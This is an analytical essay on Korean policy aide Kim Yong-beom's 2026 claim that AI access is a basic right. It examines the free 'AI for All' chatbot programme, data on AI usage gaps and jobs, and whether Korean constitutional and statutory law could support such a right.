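# The South Korean presidential aide's claim that access to AI is a basic right

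## What Kim Yong-beom said and what he was defending

On 21 July 2026 Kim Yong-beom, chief of staff for policy to South Korea's president, wrote on Facebook that "access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right". The government was preparing AI for All, a programme to give everyone in the country free use of an AI chatbot, along with AI tools for dealing with public services. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) briefed reporters on the programme the same day, and Kim cited it in his post as a practical example of what he meant.

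Kim is a former vice finance minister whose office at the Blue House, the seat of the presidency, coordinates economic and social policy for President Lee Jae Myung. He heads no ministry, but he works closely with the president. Financial News (2026) lists him alongside the president's chief of staff and the director of national security in its report on a meeting about future government spending. On the day of the post, he took a question from Lee at a Cabinet meeting.

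*AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026), a *Korea Times* report, describes the programme that Kim was defending. The ministry plans to launch a general-purpose chatbot in 2026, along with agents, which are programs that help people find and apply for public services. From 2027 it wants to develop these into personal assistants for managing money, studying and planning for retirement. Government-selected companies will run the services, mostly on Korean-developed models and with public support for their computing, and must keep the essential functions free. Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the *JoongAng Ilbo*, reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told Lee at a Cabinet meeting to expect a launch in November or December.

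### An essay about markets

Kim titled the post "In the AI era, the state organizes the market", and most of it is about that role. The fullest account in English, Financial News' *The state should open the AI market and then step back* (2026), begins with his description of the present market, which he calls small because it consists of individuals paying for chatbot subscriptions. The large market would be AI that helps doctors treat patients, works in classrooms and handles complaints at government offices. Kim thinks this market is locked rather than empty, because hospitals, regulators and companies are each waiting for somebody else to go first. He describes China's answer as the state making all the investment at once and giving the whole population large amounts of free use. Seo (서, 2026), in *김용범 “AI시대 국가는 선수가 아닌 심판”*, quotes his objection that this method does not stop at opening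 the door but goes on to ownership and control. Kim argues that South Korea's state should help the market get started and then step back. It would step in through AI for All, with free Korean-made AI to build up demand and data, and public agents to take on the risk of first adoption.

In Financial News's account, Kim turns to the right to AI only after all this. He argues that AI now determines people's opportunities and growth, so the state must make sure that no citizen is excluded. Access is therefore a basic right, and the state should treat AI as it treats primary education and public health, which it does not provide for profit. He adds that guaranteeing every citizen a minimum of computing is different from handing out cash welfare. Returning to markets, he warns that a state that connects the market can easily become one that "clings to specific companies", so it must stay open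 to newcomers, make firms compete on performance, and leave once the market works by itself. He says the state should be the referee and not the biggest player. Kim ends with a metaphor in which Korea has plenty of beads, but they lie scattered and the state's job is to thread them.

Kim also argues from national security, as Choi (최, 2026) reports in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. He writes that a country that leaves the foundation of the intelligence it uses entirely to others is helpless when supply stops, prices rise or the other side changes its policy. He points out that the United States and China already treat their own AI foundations as a security matter. *김용범 "AI 시대, 국가 역할은 시장 여는 것"* (NewsTomato [뉴스토마토], 2026) reports his view that if the benefit of narrowing gaps between people exceeds the public money spent, the work is justified whether or not it ever becomes self-sustaining.

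That makes at least four reasons for one programme: it opens a market, it protects the country, it satisfies a right, and it may be worth more than it costs. They are compatible but differ in what they imply. The cost-benefit reason is conditional, and someone could do the calculation and find that the programme isn't worth the money. People who assert a right usually mean that it holds whatever the calculation shows. A programme meant to start a market also has a natural end, once the market has started, while the idea of a right doesn't suggest an end date. Kim does not rank these reasons, at least in anything the newspapers quote, but the post is more about industrial policy than about rights.

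### Kim's wording and the reporters' wording

*'AI기본권' 기업주도 생태계가 답이다* (2026), an editorial in the *Electronic Times* (전자신문), contains the exact Korean sentence: "AI에 대한 접근은 이제 하나의 기본권으로 보아야 한다". Its literal meaning is close to "access to AI must now be seen as a basic right", so Bahk's English version is fair. *Gibonkwon* (기본권) is the Korean term for a fundamental right under the constitution, though politicians also use it more loosely.

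Kim said that access to AI "must be seen as" a basic right. He was urging people to adopt this view, which suggests that the law did not already settle the question. The *Korea Times* headline, "AI access is now basic right", presents his recommendation as an established fact. Seoul Shinmun (서울신문), in *김용범 “AI는 기본권…국민 누구도 배제 없이 국가가 챙겨야”* (2026), goes further and quotes Kim as saying that AI itself is a basic right. A right to AI could mean almost anything, including a right to the best model on sale, while a right of access at least raises the question of what people should have access to, and how much.

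Bahk opens with the statement that AI should be treated as a basic right "rather than a luxury". This contrast appears to be Bahk's rather than Kim's. It is outside quotation marks, and neither the long summary in Financial News nor the Korean quotations in NewsTomato, Choi and Seo contain anything like it. All these reports quote only parts of the post, so Kim could conceivably have used the word elsewhere in it. The contrast is also slightly misleading, because Kim's own contrasts are with cash payments and services provided for profit, and he does not appear to argue against anyone who considers AI a luxury.

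It is also unclear whether Kim used the phrase "productive welfare". The *Electronic Times* editorial puts it in single quotation marks when praising his idea of a computing minimum, but Korean newspapers use such marks for emphasis and labels as well as speech. The reports that quote him at length do not include the phrase. They do include a sentence that Bahk quotes directly: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce." The proposal to guarantee every citizen a minimum level of computing is available in English only in paraphrase, from Bahk and Financial News, and neither gives an amount.

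Bahk and NewsTomato place Kim's image of a fishing rod in different contexts. In Bahk, it directly follows the line about cash and computing in the same quotation: the policy is less like giving someone a fish, or teaching them to fish, than like putting a rod in everyone's hands. NewsTomato attaches the image to the "AI basic society", the Lee government's phrase for a society in which every citizen has a guaranteed minimum of access to AI. There Kim writes that the market, once threaded together, leads to this society, in which more people will take part in making AI as well as using it. This small difference affects what the rod stands for. It represents the computing that the state guarantees in Bahk's version, and something closer to a place in the economy in NewsTomato's.

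Kim's wording calls for particular care because a paraphrase of one of his earlier posts had already caused a dispute. In May 2026 he published "A Country at a Different Level", in which, according to Asia Business Daily's (2026) summary, he called for a new social contract to spread the gains from AI infrastructure beyond certain companies and asset owners. Some outlets reported that he wanted to distribute companies' excess profits to the public. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom Meant 'Excess Tax Revenue'* (2026), President Lee insisted that Kim had been talking about surplus tax revenue and accused the outlets of editing the statement into "malicious fake news".

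### Where the idea came from

Lee wanted to make AI free for everyone before Kim wrote his post. In March 2025, as leader of the opposition Democratic Party, Lee discussed AI with a group of experts on a YouTube channel that the party's think tank runs. A picture caption in *K-Nvidia* dates the broadcast to 2 March. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges*, Lee said one of his goals was the chance "for all citizens to use generative AI without paying money". Generative AI produces text, images and other content on request.

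Lee tied this goal to what he calls the basic society, in which the community guarantees the essentials of each person's life. He wanted a "safety mat", firmer than a safety net, that keeps people alive even when they fall. He expected AI to supply the money for such a society. He said that if a company as large as the American chipmaker Nvidia emerged in Korea and the people held 30 per cent of its shares, the country might not have to rely so heavily on taxes.

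In 2025, free AI came with the argument that the public should own part of whatever AI produces. Sixteen months later, Kim defended the free service by arguing that the state should own as little as possible. The emphasis has shifted considerably, although a public shareholding is not the same as the state control that Kim criticises in China, and one government could want both a stake in AI companies and an open market.

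The phrase "AI basic society" adds AI to Lee's older slogan. Kim Won-bae describes it as one of Lee's campaign pledges, with AI for All as one part of it. The phrase appeared again in August 2025, when the committee that drew up the new government's agenda presented its work. Asia Business Daily's critical report, *National Policy Planning Committee's 'AI Action Plan' Falls Short*, counted it among slogans without concrete plans. By February 2026 it was part of official planning. The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) arranges policy under three pillars and twelve strategic areas in *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. The AI basic society is the eleventh area. The third pillar is a contribution to a *global* AI basic society, so the phrase describes both a domestic aim and something for South Korea to promote abroad.

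Kim approached the subject through production, posting a "theory of the AI production revolution" on 5 July 2026. Sung (2026), in *AI Is a Production Revolution, and Better Distribution Can Enable Greater Production*, quotes his central comparison, that the internet was an information revolution and AI is a production revolution. Kim uses the term to mean a historic shift in which the cost, time and scale of production all change at once, according to Moon (문, 2026), in *김용범 "기업이 AI 만들지만…전력망 만드는 건 국가의 일"*. He wrote that companies can make AI, but power grids, industrial sites and supply chains are the state's work. Financial News (2026) reported that he followed with posts on 11 and 12 July about semiconductor manufacturing, which he called "new national power".

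On 17 July he announced that he would explore a "new theory of the state" and a "new theory of public finance". Seoul Shinmun's *김용범 “韓, AI 혁명 가장 빠르고 전방위적…신국가론·신재정론 집중”* (2026) summarises the second: public finance must go beyond distribution and organise the country's productive capacity. According to Kim Ji-yeon (김, 2026) in *김용범 “AI, 거대한 물적기반 요구…국가 과제는 생산능력 관계 조직”*, he said the next day that the state's task was to organise the whole web of relations in which productive capacity arises. He added that AI needs a physical base as large as that of heavy industry, and sometimes larger. He published the post about the market three days later.

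Kim uses the verb "organise" throughout the series, but what he wants the state to organise keeps changing. On 5 July he wanted it to organise the entire country as a single production platform, and wrote that the state was no longer the market's regulator. By 21 July he wanted the state to be a referee that neither produces nor controls. The two positions can be reconciled, since the first post concerns electricity and land while the second concerns who makes and sells AI. But little in the earlier posts suggested that Kim would insist so strongly on the state's withdrawal in the later one, which may partly be an answer to people who found the earlier posts too statist.

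Kim's appeal to a basic right was also new. In his earlier July posts, as the newspapers report them, he justifies social spending by what it adds to output. Moon quotes him as writing that education is an investment that reproduces productive capacity, not welfare. Kim describes welfare as an investment too, one that carries the "excess profits" of the production revolution over to the next generation (the phrase that had caused the trouble in May). On this reasoning, the state equips people so that they will produce more. A basic right is a different kind of reason, because people who will never produce much also have it. Kim added this reason on 21 July without giving up the first, and his line about cash and computing is still framed in terms of production.

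### What standing the post has

The post is a senior official's published reasoning, not a law or a Cabinet decision, so nobody could use it to demand a service from a government office. Still, it carries more weight than an official's passing remark. Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge* describes Kim's Facebook page as a major channel for reading the direction of the government's economic policy. The title, which refers to South Korea's main share index, suggests that investors were thought to follow the page closely. Lee's defence of the May post also suggests that Kim's posts carry weight.

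The programme does not depend on the post. At the ministry's briefing, Gong Jin-ho, its director of AI policy planning, explained the philosophy of AI for All, and the remarks Bahk quotes do not include the word "right". Gong said essential AI services should be "available to everyone easily and without financial burden", and that access would stay free as the services grew more sophisticated. A ministry can adopt that policy for many reasons and can later drop it. Kim's claim is stronger because it would make free access something the state owes its citizens. He bases it on the factual claim that AI now determines what opportunities people have.

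## The argument that AI access decides people's opportunities

Kim's case for the right takes up only a few sentences of the post, and a reader has to supply some of the steps. Written out in full, the argument would go something like this:

1. AI now determines people's opportunities and growth.
2. If the state leaves AI to the market, some people will go without it.
3. The state must make sure that nobody goes without something that determines opportunity.
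4. Access to AI is therefore a basic right.

Kim states the first claim and the conclusion outright. He states the third claim only for AI, when he writes that the state must ensure "no citizen is left standing outside that door", in Bahk's translation. The general version of that claim does not appear in the published quotations, but his argument depends on something like it. Governments leave many important things to private life, so AI's importance alone would not give the state a duty.

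The argument doesn't include a claim that the market fails to give individuals access to AI. In Financial News's account, the failure Kim describes is a standstill among hospitals, regulators and companies. The market in chatbot subscriptions already works. A hospital's reluctance to buy diagnostic software doesn't show that a pensioner can't get a chatbot, so the argument for a right needs separate evidence about individuals.

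The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion, because a government can have a duty without each citizen holding a matching right. It ought to keep prices stable, for instance, but nobody has a personal right to low inflation. I will grant Kim that the government owes each person a duty to leave nobody out, and focus on the problems with the other steps.

### What AI does to people's prospects

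The newspapers report several versions of the claim about opportunity. In the sentence Bahk quotes, AI itself is becoming "a force that determines people's opportunities and growth". Bahk's paraphrase is that *access* to AI will increasingly determine opportunities for education, work and economic growth. Seoul Shinmun summarises Kim as saying that differences in people's *ability to use* AI can lead to gaps in income, opportunity and growth. The version about access most naturally supports a right of access, while the obvious remedy for differences in ability is to teach people to use AI.

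The claim that AI itself, rather than access to it, decides people's opportunities is the easiest version of the argument to believe, but it gives Kim the least support for a right to access. AI can change the prospects of people who never use a chatbot, because their employer has bought it or an official uses it to assess them.

*이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a 2025 policy paper by Jang Ji-yeon (장지연) of the Korea Labor Institute, includes the example of a Korean electronics company where a system that inspects components reduced the quality-control staff from between 20 and 30 people to two or three. The remaining workers took on more skilled work, managing the system and analysing data. AI determined the opportunities of everyone in that department, but free use of a chatbot at home would probably have made little difference to who stayed.

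Jang also describes game and advertising studios where image generators cut the time needed to create a character from between seven and ten days to one day. People who can't draw can now enter the trade, but the studios employ fewer designers, particularly those with three to six years' experience. Access does matter here because newcomers need the tool to get in, but the same tool has made mid-career designers easier to replace.

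Jang cites a Bank of Korea study from August 2025 in which 51.8 per cent of Korean workers had used generative AI for their jobs, about twice the American figure of 26.5 per cent. They used it for five to seven hours a week, compared with between half an hour and just over two hours in the United States.

Researchers disagree about who gains from AI. Jang cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which less experienced and less skilled workers benefited most, which narrowed the productivity gap. Other studies in the same review suggest that efficiency gains are larger at the bottom and top of the income distribution, and that most of the harm falls on workers in the middle. Jang thinks it is too early to tell which account is right. The two may not conflict, since AI could even out performance within an occupation while making some occupations less valuable than others.

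Productivity gains also may not raise pay. Many of the studies that Jang reviews predict that AI will reduce the share of national income that goes to wages. None of the findings above isolates the effect of AI access on a person's earnings, the effect that matters most to Kim's argument.

The evidence on jobs is more worrying. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 per cent, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 9 per cent. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI tends to automate the work, and employment grew where AI tends to assist the worker. This is consistent with AI reducing the number of entry-level jobs, though payroll records can't rule out other causes.

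Jang knew of no study of Korean data that had confirmed job losses from AI. But youth employment was falling. In August 2025, 45.1 per cent of Koreans aged 15 to 29 had jobs, down 1.6 percentage points in a year, and the rate had fallen for 16 months in a row. Jang attributes the fall to companies hiring fewer people because they expect AI to improve. This is plausible, but the Korean research has not established it. Koreans in their twenties are the country's heaviest users of generative AI. They might be doing worse without it, but access has evidently not been enough to secure their opportunities.

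### AI tutors and learning

Jang's evidence is about work, but access to AI doesn't guarantee opportunity in education either. Suppose two schools give every pupil the same AI tutor. In the first, teachers build it into their lessons and check what pupils do with it. In the second, pupils only get a login, and most of them either ignore the tutor or have it do their homework. We would expect pupils at the first school to learn more, even though both groups have the same access.

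Even the first school could be a problem for Kim's argument if its stronger pupils gained most from the tutor. The average would rise, but the gap between stronger and weaker pupils would widen, and Kim is worried about gaps. Giving everyone access would then increase inequality even though nobody was excluded.

If the claim means that access to AI now determines people's opportunities, it therefore goes further than the evidence about work. The evidence does support the weaker claim that access can help people considerably under the right conditions. Kim could fairly answer that AI is improving quickly and that studies of older tools understate what people will lose by going without it. Bahk's translation, in which AI "becomes" a decisive force, fits that answer better than Financial News's, in which it has already become one. Official discussion has kept to the more cautious version. In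 November 2026 the National Information Society Agency (NIA), the state's digital agency, held a forum on legal changes to protect vulnerable users and narrow gaps in AI use. Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026) reported on the forum under the headline *AI 격차가 삶의 격차로 이어질 수도…NIA, 법제도 개선 논의*, according to which the AI gap *could* lead to a gap in people's lives.

### Who goes without AI

Nam (2026) reports in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that the government estimates about 23 million people in South Korea, or 44.5 per cent of the population, use generative AI. The percentage matches the science ministry's 2025 Survey on Internet Usage, which covered 50,750 people aged three and over. DigitalToday, a technology news site, describes the 44.5 per cent as people who *have used* generative AI. That includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once, so the number of regular users must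 be lower.

The ministry's figure was 33.3 per cent a year earlier, and other surveys also show rapid growth. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, found that 38.9 per cent of its panel had used generative AI in 2025, up from 12.3 per cent in 2023, as Son Seul-gi (손슬기) reports for DigitalToday. Microsoft put usage in Korea at 40.6 per cent in June 2026, up 3.5 percentage points from the previous quarter, according to Cho Byeo-ri (조벼리, 2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*. These organisations evidently count differently, so their figures do not form a single series. But a large part of the population was still not using generative AI when Kim wrote his post.

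Age separates users from non-users more sharply than any other factor in the published figures. The table combines DigitalToday's figures with the age breakdown in NewsTomato's *생성형 AI 경험률 60대 14% 그쳐…KT, 은퇴자 활용 AI 교육 확대* (2026). All the figures come from the ministry's survey.

| Group | Have used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone aged 3 and over | 44.5% |
| People in their 20s | 75.3% |
| People in their 30s | 71.1% |
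| People in their 60s | 14.3% |
| People aged 70 and over | 4.9% |
| Office workers | 71.9% |
| Residents of Seoul | 52.8% |

The rate also varies by place, though less. Sejong, the administrative capital, had the highest at 53.2 per cent, just ahead of Daejeon and Seoul. The countryside is falling further behind. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of people who had used generative AI rose by 12.8 percentage points in cities and by 4.2 in farming and fishing areas, according to figures from the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee that Jung Chi-yeon (정치연, 2026) cites in *[ET톡] AI 시대, 지역 격차 줄여야*.

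For income and disability, the closest official evidence is the ministry's survey of the digital divide, published in March 2026. It covers digital technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. DigitalToday reports that the overall digital level of vulnerable groups was 77.9 per cent of the general public's. Asia Business Daily's *Four Out of Ten Adolescents Are Overdependent on Smartphones* gives figures of 71.8 per cent for older people, 80.6 per cent for farmers and fishers, 84.1 per cent for people with disabilities and 97 per cent for people on low incomes.

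I find the last figure the most surprising, because a free service helps most directly with lack of money, and people on low incomes are almost level with everyone else. The survey's three components show a similar pattern. Vulnerable groups score 96.6 per cent for access, 80.5 per cent for use and 65.9 per cent for competence, so they have nearly caught up in getting online but remain about a third behind in knowing what to do there. AI could be different, because a good AI service may cost more than basic internet use. Still, Korea's experience with earlier technology suggests that people can get access well before they get the skill.

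Surveys conflict on why people don't use AI. In the ministry's survey, 49.5 per cent of non-users cited a lack of interest or need, and about a quarter of those aged 60 and over said they did not know how to use it. In the institute's panel, 63.5 per cent of non-users cited not knowing how or finding it hard to learn, and 59.2 per cent said the cost was a burden. The institute must have let people give several reasons, since the percentages add up to far more than 100. It also surveyed only people aged 18 to 72 who use smartphones and the internet daily, which leaves out many of the least experienced.

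These answers support different policies. People who can't afford AI are excluded from it, so Kim's claim that the state must leave nobody outside clearly applies to them. People who see no use for AI may be making a sensible choice, or may not know what it could do. The claim applies to them only if the state has good reason to think they are wrong about their own needs.

### What the free commercial services leave out

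ChatGPT and Gemini both have free versions, so the complaint about cost is puzzling at first. Most Korean users rely on these free versions. DigitalToday puts the share of people with a paid subscription at 7.9 per cent. It is unclear whether that is a share of everybody or only of users, but either way more than four in five users have no subscription. The market has therefore supplied free AI to millions of people without there being a right to it. In the ministry's survey, 41.8 per cent had used ChatGPT, 9.8 per cent Gemini and 2 per cent Clova X, a Korean service.

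Free chatbots are a serious problem for the claim that the market will leave people without AI, because anyone who can get online can use one. But the free versions generally limit use of the strongest models and reserve the longest or most demanding tasks for subscribers, and the companies can change these limits whenever they like. Someone who asks for a recipe will hardly notice the limits, but a self-employed person who wants AI to work through a year of accounts may reach them within an afternoon.

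Exclusion in Korea could therefore come to mean having only the weaker AI. Among professionals and managers, 20.6 per cent pay for a subscription, well over twice the overall rate, and Seoul has the highest rate of any region at 11.4 per cent. Choi Da-hyun (최다현, 2026), in *[창간기획] AI시대 신(新)빈부격차…“AI 못 쓰면 생산성 뒤처진다”*, reports on an *Electronic Times* survey about a possible "AI rich-poor gap". Respondents expected work to be much slower and worse without AI. Organisations that use more AI also pay more for tokens, the units of text in which companies measure AI use. The survey recorded perceptions, so it doesn't show that the gap exists, but it describes how money could matter even though basic chatbots are free.

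AI for All would remove only part of this gap. Seo describes the programme as domestic AI that anyone can use without charge or limits on quantity, but operators may charge for premium features and specialised services. If those features are the ones that raise people's productivity, the programme would still divide users between free and paid AI, as commercial services do, although its free version would offer more than usual.

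Kim could give a better answer by drawing on his argument about national security. An American company offers free ChatGPT because it finds doing so worthwhile. It could withdraw the service, fill it with advertising or weaken it, and Korean users would have no grounds for complaint. On this view, people have access now but it isn't secure, and a right would make it secure. I think this is the most convincing version of the claim about the market. But it changes the argument, because Kim would be protecting everyone against a possible future loss, which is less urgent than helping people who lack access now.

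### Access, skill and gain

People can have access to AI without knowing how to use it, or use it well without gaining anything that matters to them. Seoul's ordering kiosks illustrate the first problem, because they are free and almost everywhere, so nobody lacks access to them. *AI use triples among Seoul residents, but generational divide persists* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a city survey of 5,500 adults, in which 71.7 per cent of residents aged 55 and over had used a kiosk. Nearly two-thirds of that age group reported significant difficulty because of confusing menus and the pressure of the queue behind them.

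The same survey found that 12.2 per cent of older residents had used generative AI, compared with 63.9 per cent of those under 55. Only 19.6 per cent of the older group felt ready for the AI era. A chatbot is easier to use than a kiosk in that people can ask it questions in ordinary language, but they also have to judge whether its answers are right. Residents scored lowest on that part of the survey's AI literacy index, with 68.7 out of 100.

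In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), an analysis for the Korea Economic Institute of America, Henry Haggard distinguishes having access to AI from benefiting from it. "Access is the part a government can deliver by decision," he writes. It can choose operators, supply the processors and open the service. Whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their work and on the decisions others make about them with its help. He notes that South Korea's AI Basic Act already imposes risk-management duties in ten "high-impact" domains, including hiring and public services. In his view, the country still has to build the capacity to evaluate how AI systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

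This is a good objection to Kim's argument, because Kim starts from AI's effect on people's opportunities but then guarantees them access to AI. If an employer's AI wrongly rejects a job applicant, a free chatbot does not restore her opportunity. She needs an explanation, or someone with the power to correct the decision.

The best reply is that a right should concern something the state can provide. A government can't promise that everyone will gain from AI, just as it can't promise that every pupil will do well at school. Many of the gains do at least require access, and an opportunity is by definition something a person may fail to use. The reply is stronger for the public-service agents, because an agent that finds a benefit a person is entitled to and helps her apply for it could deliver a gain directly, without requiring much skill from her.

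But a government can decide to pay for teachers as well as access. Jung Hyun-jung (정현정, 2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*, quotes the science minister as saying that everyone should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, and use it without worrying about the cost. The free service achieves only the second of these aims. NewsTomato reports that the government is expanding its AI digital learning centres and that KT, a telecoms company, is training older instructors to teach people their own age. Given who is missing from the usage figures, this teaching may do more to include people than the chatbot.

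Seoul's city government planned a pilot to give 500,000 people aged 19 to 29 vouchers for generative AI and practical training. In September 2026 a city council committee cut the pilot's entire supplementary budget of 5.625 billion won, although a later budget review could restore it, as Jung Hyun-jung reports in *[ET톡] AI 사다리를 걷어차서는 안 되는 이유* (2026). The budget works out at 11,250 won per person. The training makes sense, because a voucher does not teach anyone to use AI well. But the age group is an odd choice if the aim is to reach people who are left out, since people in their twenties are more likely to have used AI than any older group in the national figures.

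### Cars, English and private tutoring

Even if access to AI shapes opportunity and some people will go without it, Kim still needs the rule that the state must ensure everyone has whatever shapes opportunity. That rule looks much too broad. People in rural Korea may need a car to take some jobs. Fluent English helps applicants at large companies, and private tutoring helps children compete for places at the best universities. Money affects who has each of these, yet Korean governments do not call any of them a basic right.

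Kim could accept the rule and conclude that people have a right to all three, but I doubt he would want to. He would do better to look for a difference between AI and the other cases.

Giving everyone free AI is more feasible than giving everyone a car or a tutor, because serving one more chatbot user costs far less. But low cost doesn't make something a right, since many cheap goods, such as umbrellas, aren't rights.

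Competition is a better way to distinguish AI from tutoring. Parents buy tutoring partly to put their child ahead of other children, and if every child had an equally good tutor, the ranking would stay much the same. If computing helps people produce, as Kim says, AI may be different. A shopkeeper who uses AI to do her accounts faster does not slow down anyone else's. But in job applications and university admissions, AI can become another expense in the same competition. This difference therefore supports access to AI for producing things much more than access for getting ahead of others.

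Kim could also argue that the state owes people education, public services and perhaps a fair chance of work, and may choose how to provide them. It runs buses for people without cars, teaches English in schools and broadcasts free exam lectures on EBS, the public education channel. AI would be another way to meet these obligations. This argument would be enough to defend much of AI for All, but it would make access to AI less basic than Kim says, since other means, such as a patient official at a counter, could meet the same obligations.

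I think the most persuasive difference is dependence. A person can live reasonably well without something until institutions begin to assume that everyone has it. Seoul's older residents did not need to understand kiosks when restaurants had staff to take orders. Generative AI had not reached that point in 2025, when more than half the population had never used it and about half of those people saw no need to. But if government offices come to expect applications through AI agents, people who can't use an agent will lose access to services they already have a claim to, and the state will be responsible for the loss. It would then owe them either the agent and help using it, or a staffed counter. This argument is strong for the public-service agents and much weaker for the general-purpose chatbot.

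## What "basic right" means in Korean law

A pensioner who can't use the AI agent that replaced a staffed counter has a good moral complaint, but what she can do about it depends on the law. Koreans use the word *gibonkwon* (basic right) for at least three things, and courts treat them very differently.

A constitutional right binds the whole state, including the National Assembly, and the Constitutional Court can enforce it. A statutory entitlement comes from an ordinary act of the Assembly. Courts enforce it too, but a later Assembly can repeal the act. A political commitment is a government's public statement of what it will do for people. Courts can't enforce it, though voters can punish a government that breaks it.

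Any right needs a holder, someone who owes the holder something, and a definition of what is owed. A legal right also needs a remedy, which is something the holder can do if the duty isn't met. South Korea's basic livelihood benefit has all four. Households below a published income line hold the right, the state owes them money, and a formula sets the amount. If an official turns a household away, it can appeal and then sue.

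Kim's right to AI has a holder (he writes that no citizen may be left outside) and a duty-bearer (the state). Its content is vague, because "access to AI" could mean anything from ten free questions a day to unlimited use of the best model in the country. The published quotations don't mention a remedy. So his claim is much closer to a political commitment than to a legal right.

Officials have described the wider aim in similar terms. DigitalToday reports that Yoo Jae-yeon, who heads the social subcommittee of the National AI Strategy Committee, called the AI basic society "a policy goal" at a meeting with civic groups in early 2026.

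Others use the word *gibonkwon* as broadly as Kim does. In June 2026 a research group on the "financial basic right" began work on guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access to finance. According to Financial News, the group regards this as an abstract right already implicit in the Constitution and wants a new statute to make it concrete. In the published quotations, Kim does not offer a comparable theory of how a declared right to AI would become law.

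President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration had already declared something close to the right Kim claims. Its Digital Bill of Rights, issued in September 2023, has articles on access to digital services without discrimination and on non-digital alternatives for people who want them. The official commentary (디지털 권리장전 해설서, 2024) leaves specific changes in the law to later research and public discussion.

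### What the Constitution could support

The current Constitution dates from 1987 and contains nothing about the internet or AI. Anyone claiming a constitutional right to AI would have to rely on one of its general provisions.

Article 10 guarantees human worth and dignity and the right to pursue happiness, and it obliges the state to protect basic human rights. It is the broadest provision, and someone could argue that a dignified life now includes AI. But in 1995 the Constitutional Court interpreted the right to pursue happiness as a freedom from state interference, not a right to demand the benefits needed for happiness. On that reading, Article 10 might help a citizen whom the government banned from using a chatbot, but it would not help her get the state to provide one.

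Article 31 gives all citizens an equal right to an education suited to their abilities. It also makes compulsory education free and obliges the state to promote lifelong education. A pupil whose school set homework that required a paid AI service would have a reasonable argument under this article, but a shopkeeper who wanted AI to help with her accounts would not. The lifelong-education clause does fit the AI training that many non-users lack.

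Article 34 is the most natural basis for Kim's claim. Its first paragraph gives citizens the right to "a life worthy of human beings", and its second requires the state to try to promote social security and welfare. The fifth requires the state to protect, under conditions set by statute, people who can't earn a living because of disability, illness or old age.

Article 37(1) forbids the state to neglect a freedom or right merely because the Constitution does not list it. Access to AI could therefore be a basic right even though the Constitution does not mention AI.

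### How the Constitutional Court treats such claims

In the leading case on social rights, decided in 1997, a married couple on public assistance complained that their 1994 benefit was below the minimum cost of living. The Court accepted that Article 34 binds every part of the state, and said the legislature and the government should aim at as decent a life for everyone as the country's resources allow. But the Court would intervene only if the state had passed no law on subsistence at all, or if its provision was so plainly unreasonable that it went beyond any acceptable discretion. It rejected the complaint after counting the couple's other benefits and discounts as well as the cash.

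If the state may lawfully pay a couple less than the minimum cost of living, the Constitutional Court is unlikely to order it to provide access to AI.

A 2002 case is a closer parallel. Disability campaigners asked the Court to rule that the health and welfare minister had a duty to introduce low-floor buses. Their claim was stronger than most people's claim to AI would be, because wheelchair users could hardly board ordinary buses. The Court still dismissed the complaint. It found that the state's general duty to protect disabled people did not imply so specific a duty, and it left the National Assembly and the government to set priorities. In 2005 a new statute on transport for people with limited mobility provided for low-floor buses. Campaigners for AI access would probably also lose in the Court and have to seek a statute from the National Assembly.

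Relying on Article 37(1) instead would mean persuading the Court to recognise a new right. The Court set out the requirements in 2009, when citizens challenged a military exercise with the United States by invoking an unlisted right to live in peace. It had accepted that right three years earlier but now rejected it. It held that there must be a special need for a new right and that the right's content must be reasonably clear. People must also be able to demand the right from somebody and enforce it in court.

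A right of access to AI is unclear, because the phrase doesn't specify which model or how much use. A guaranteed number of tokens would be clearer, but the Court would have little basis in the Constitution for choosing the number. The need for a separate right is also doubtful, because Articles 31 and 34 already protect most of the interests that Kim mentions.

The Constitutional Court sometimes recognises rights that the constitution doesn't list, and the most relevant example is the right to control one's personal information. Chang Yeo-kyeong, director of the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, tells its history in an interview in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026). In 1990 a soldier in the Defense Security Command revealed floppy disks containing the military's surveillance files on civilians. Some of the targets sued the state, and in 1998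 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their personal information. The Constitutional Court recognised this right, called informational self-determination, as a basic right in 2005, and the Personal Information Protection Act followed in 2011.

The statute came 21 years after the floppy disks, even though the demand that the state stop misusing people's files was fairly simple. In the 2005 case, the Court recognised the right but upheld the police's collection of citizens' fingerprints, so the complainants lost. A right to AI would be harder to recognise because it would require the state to provide a service.

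Amending the Constitution would avoid these difficulties. President Moon Jae-in's draft amendment of March 2018 came fairly close to Kim's subject. It would have given citizens a right to control their own information and required the state to try to prevent and correct harm from information monopolies and information gaps, but it included no right to any particular technology. The amendment failed that May, when only 114 lawmakers voted and it needed 192 votes to pass.

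### What the statutes promise

A statutory right of access to AI would most likely appear in the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, but the article headings in the Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) official text do not include one. The Act's purpose clause combines protecting "human rights and dignity" with "strengthening national competitiveness", in a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

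An amendment added Article 17-2, the provision closest to Kim's subject. Under it, national and local governments *may* pay some or all of the cost of AI products and services for people who have difficulty using them, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The amendment's main provisions were due to take effect on 21 July 2026, the day Kim published his post.

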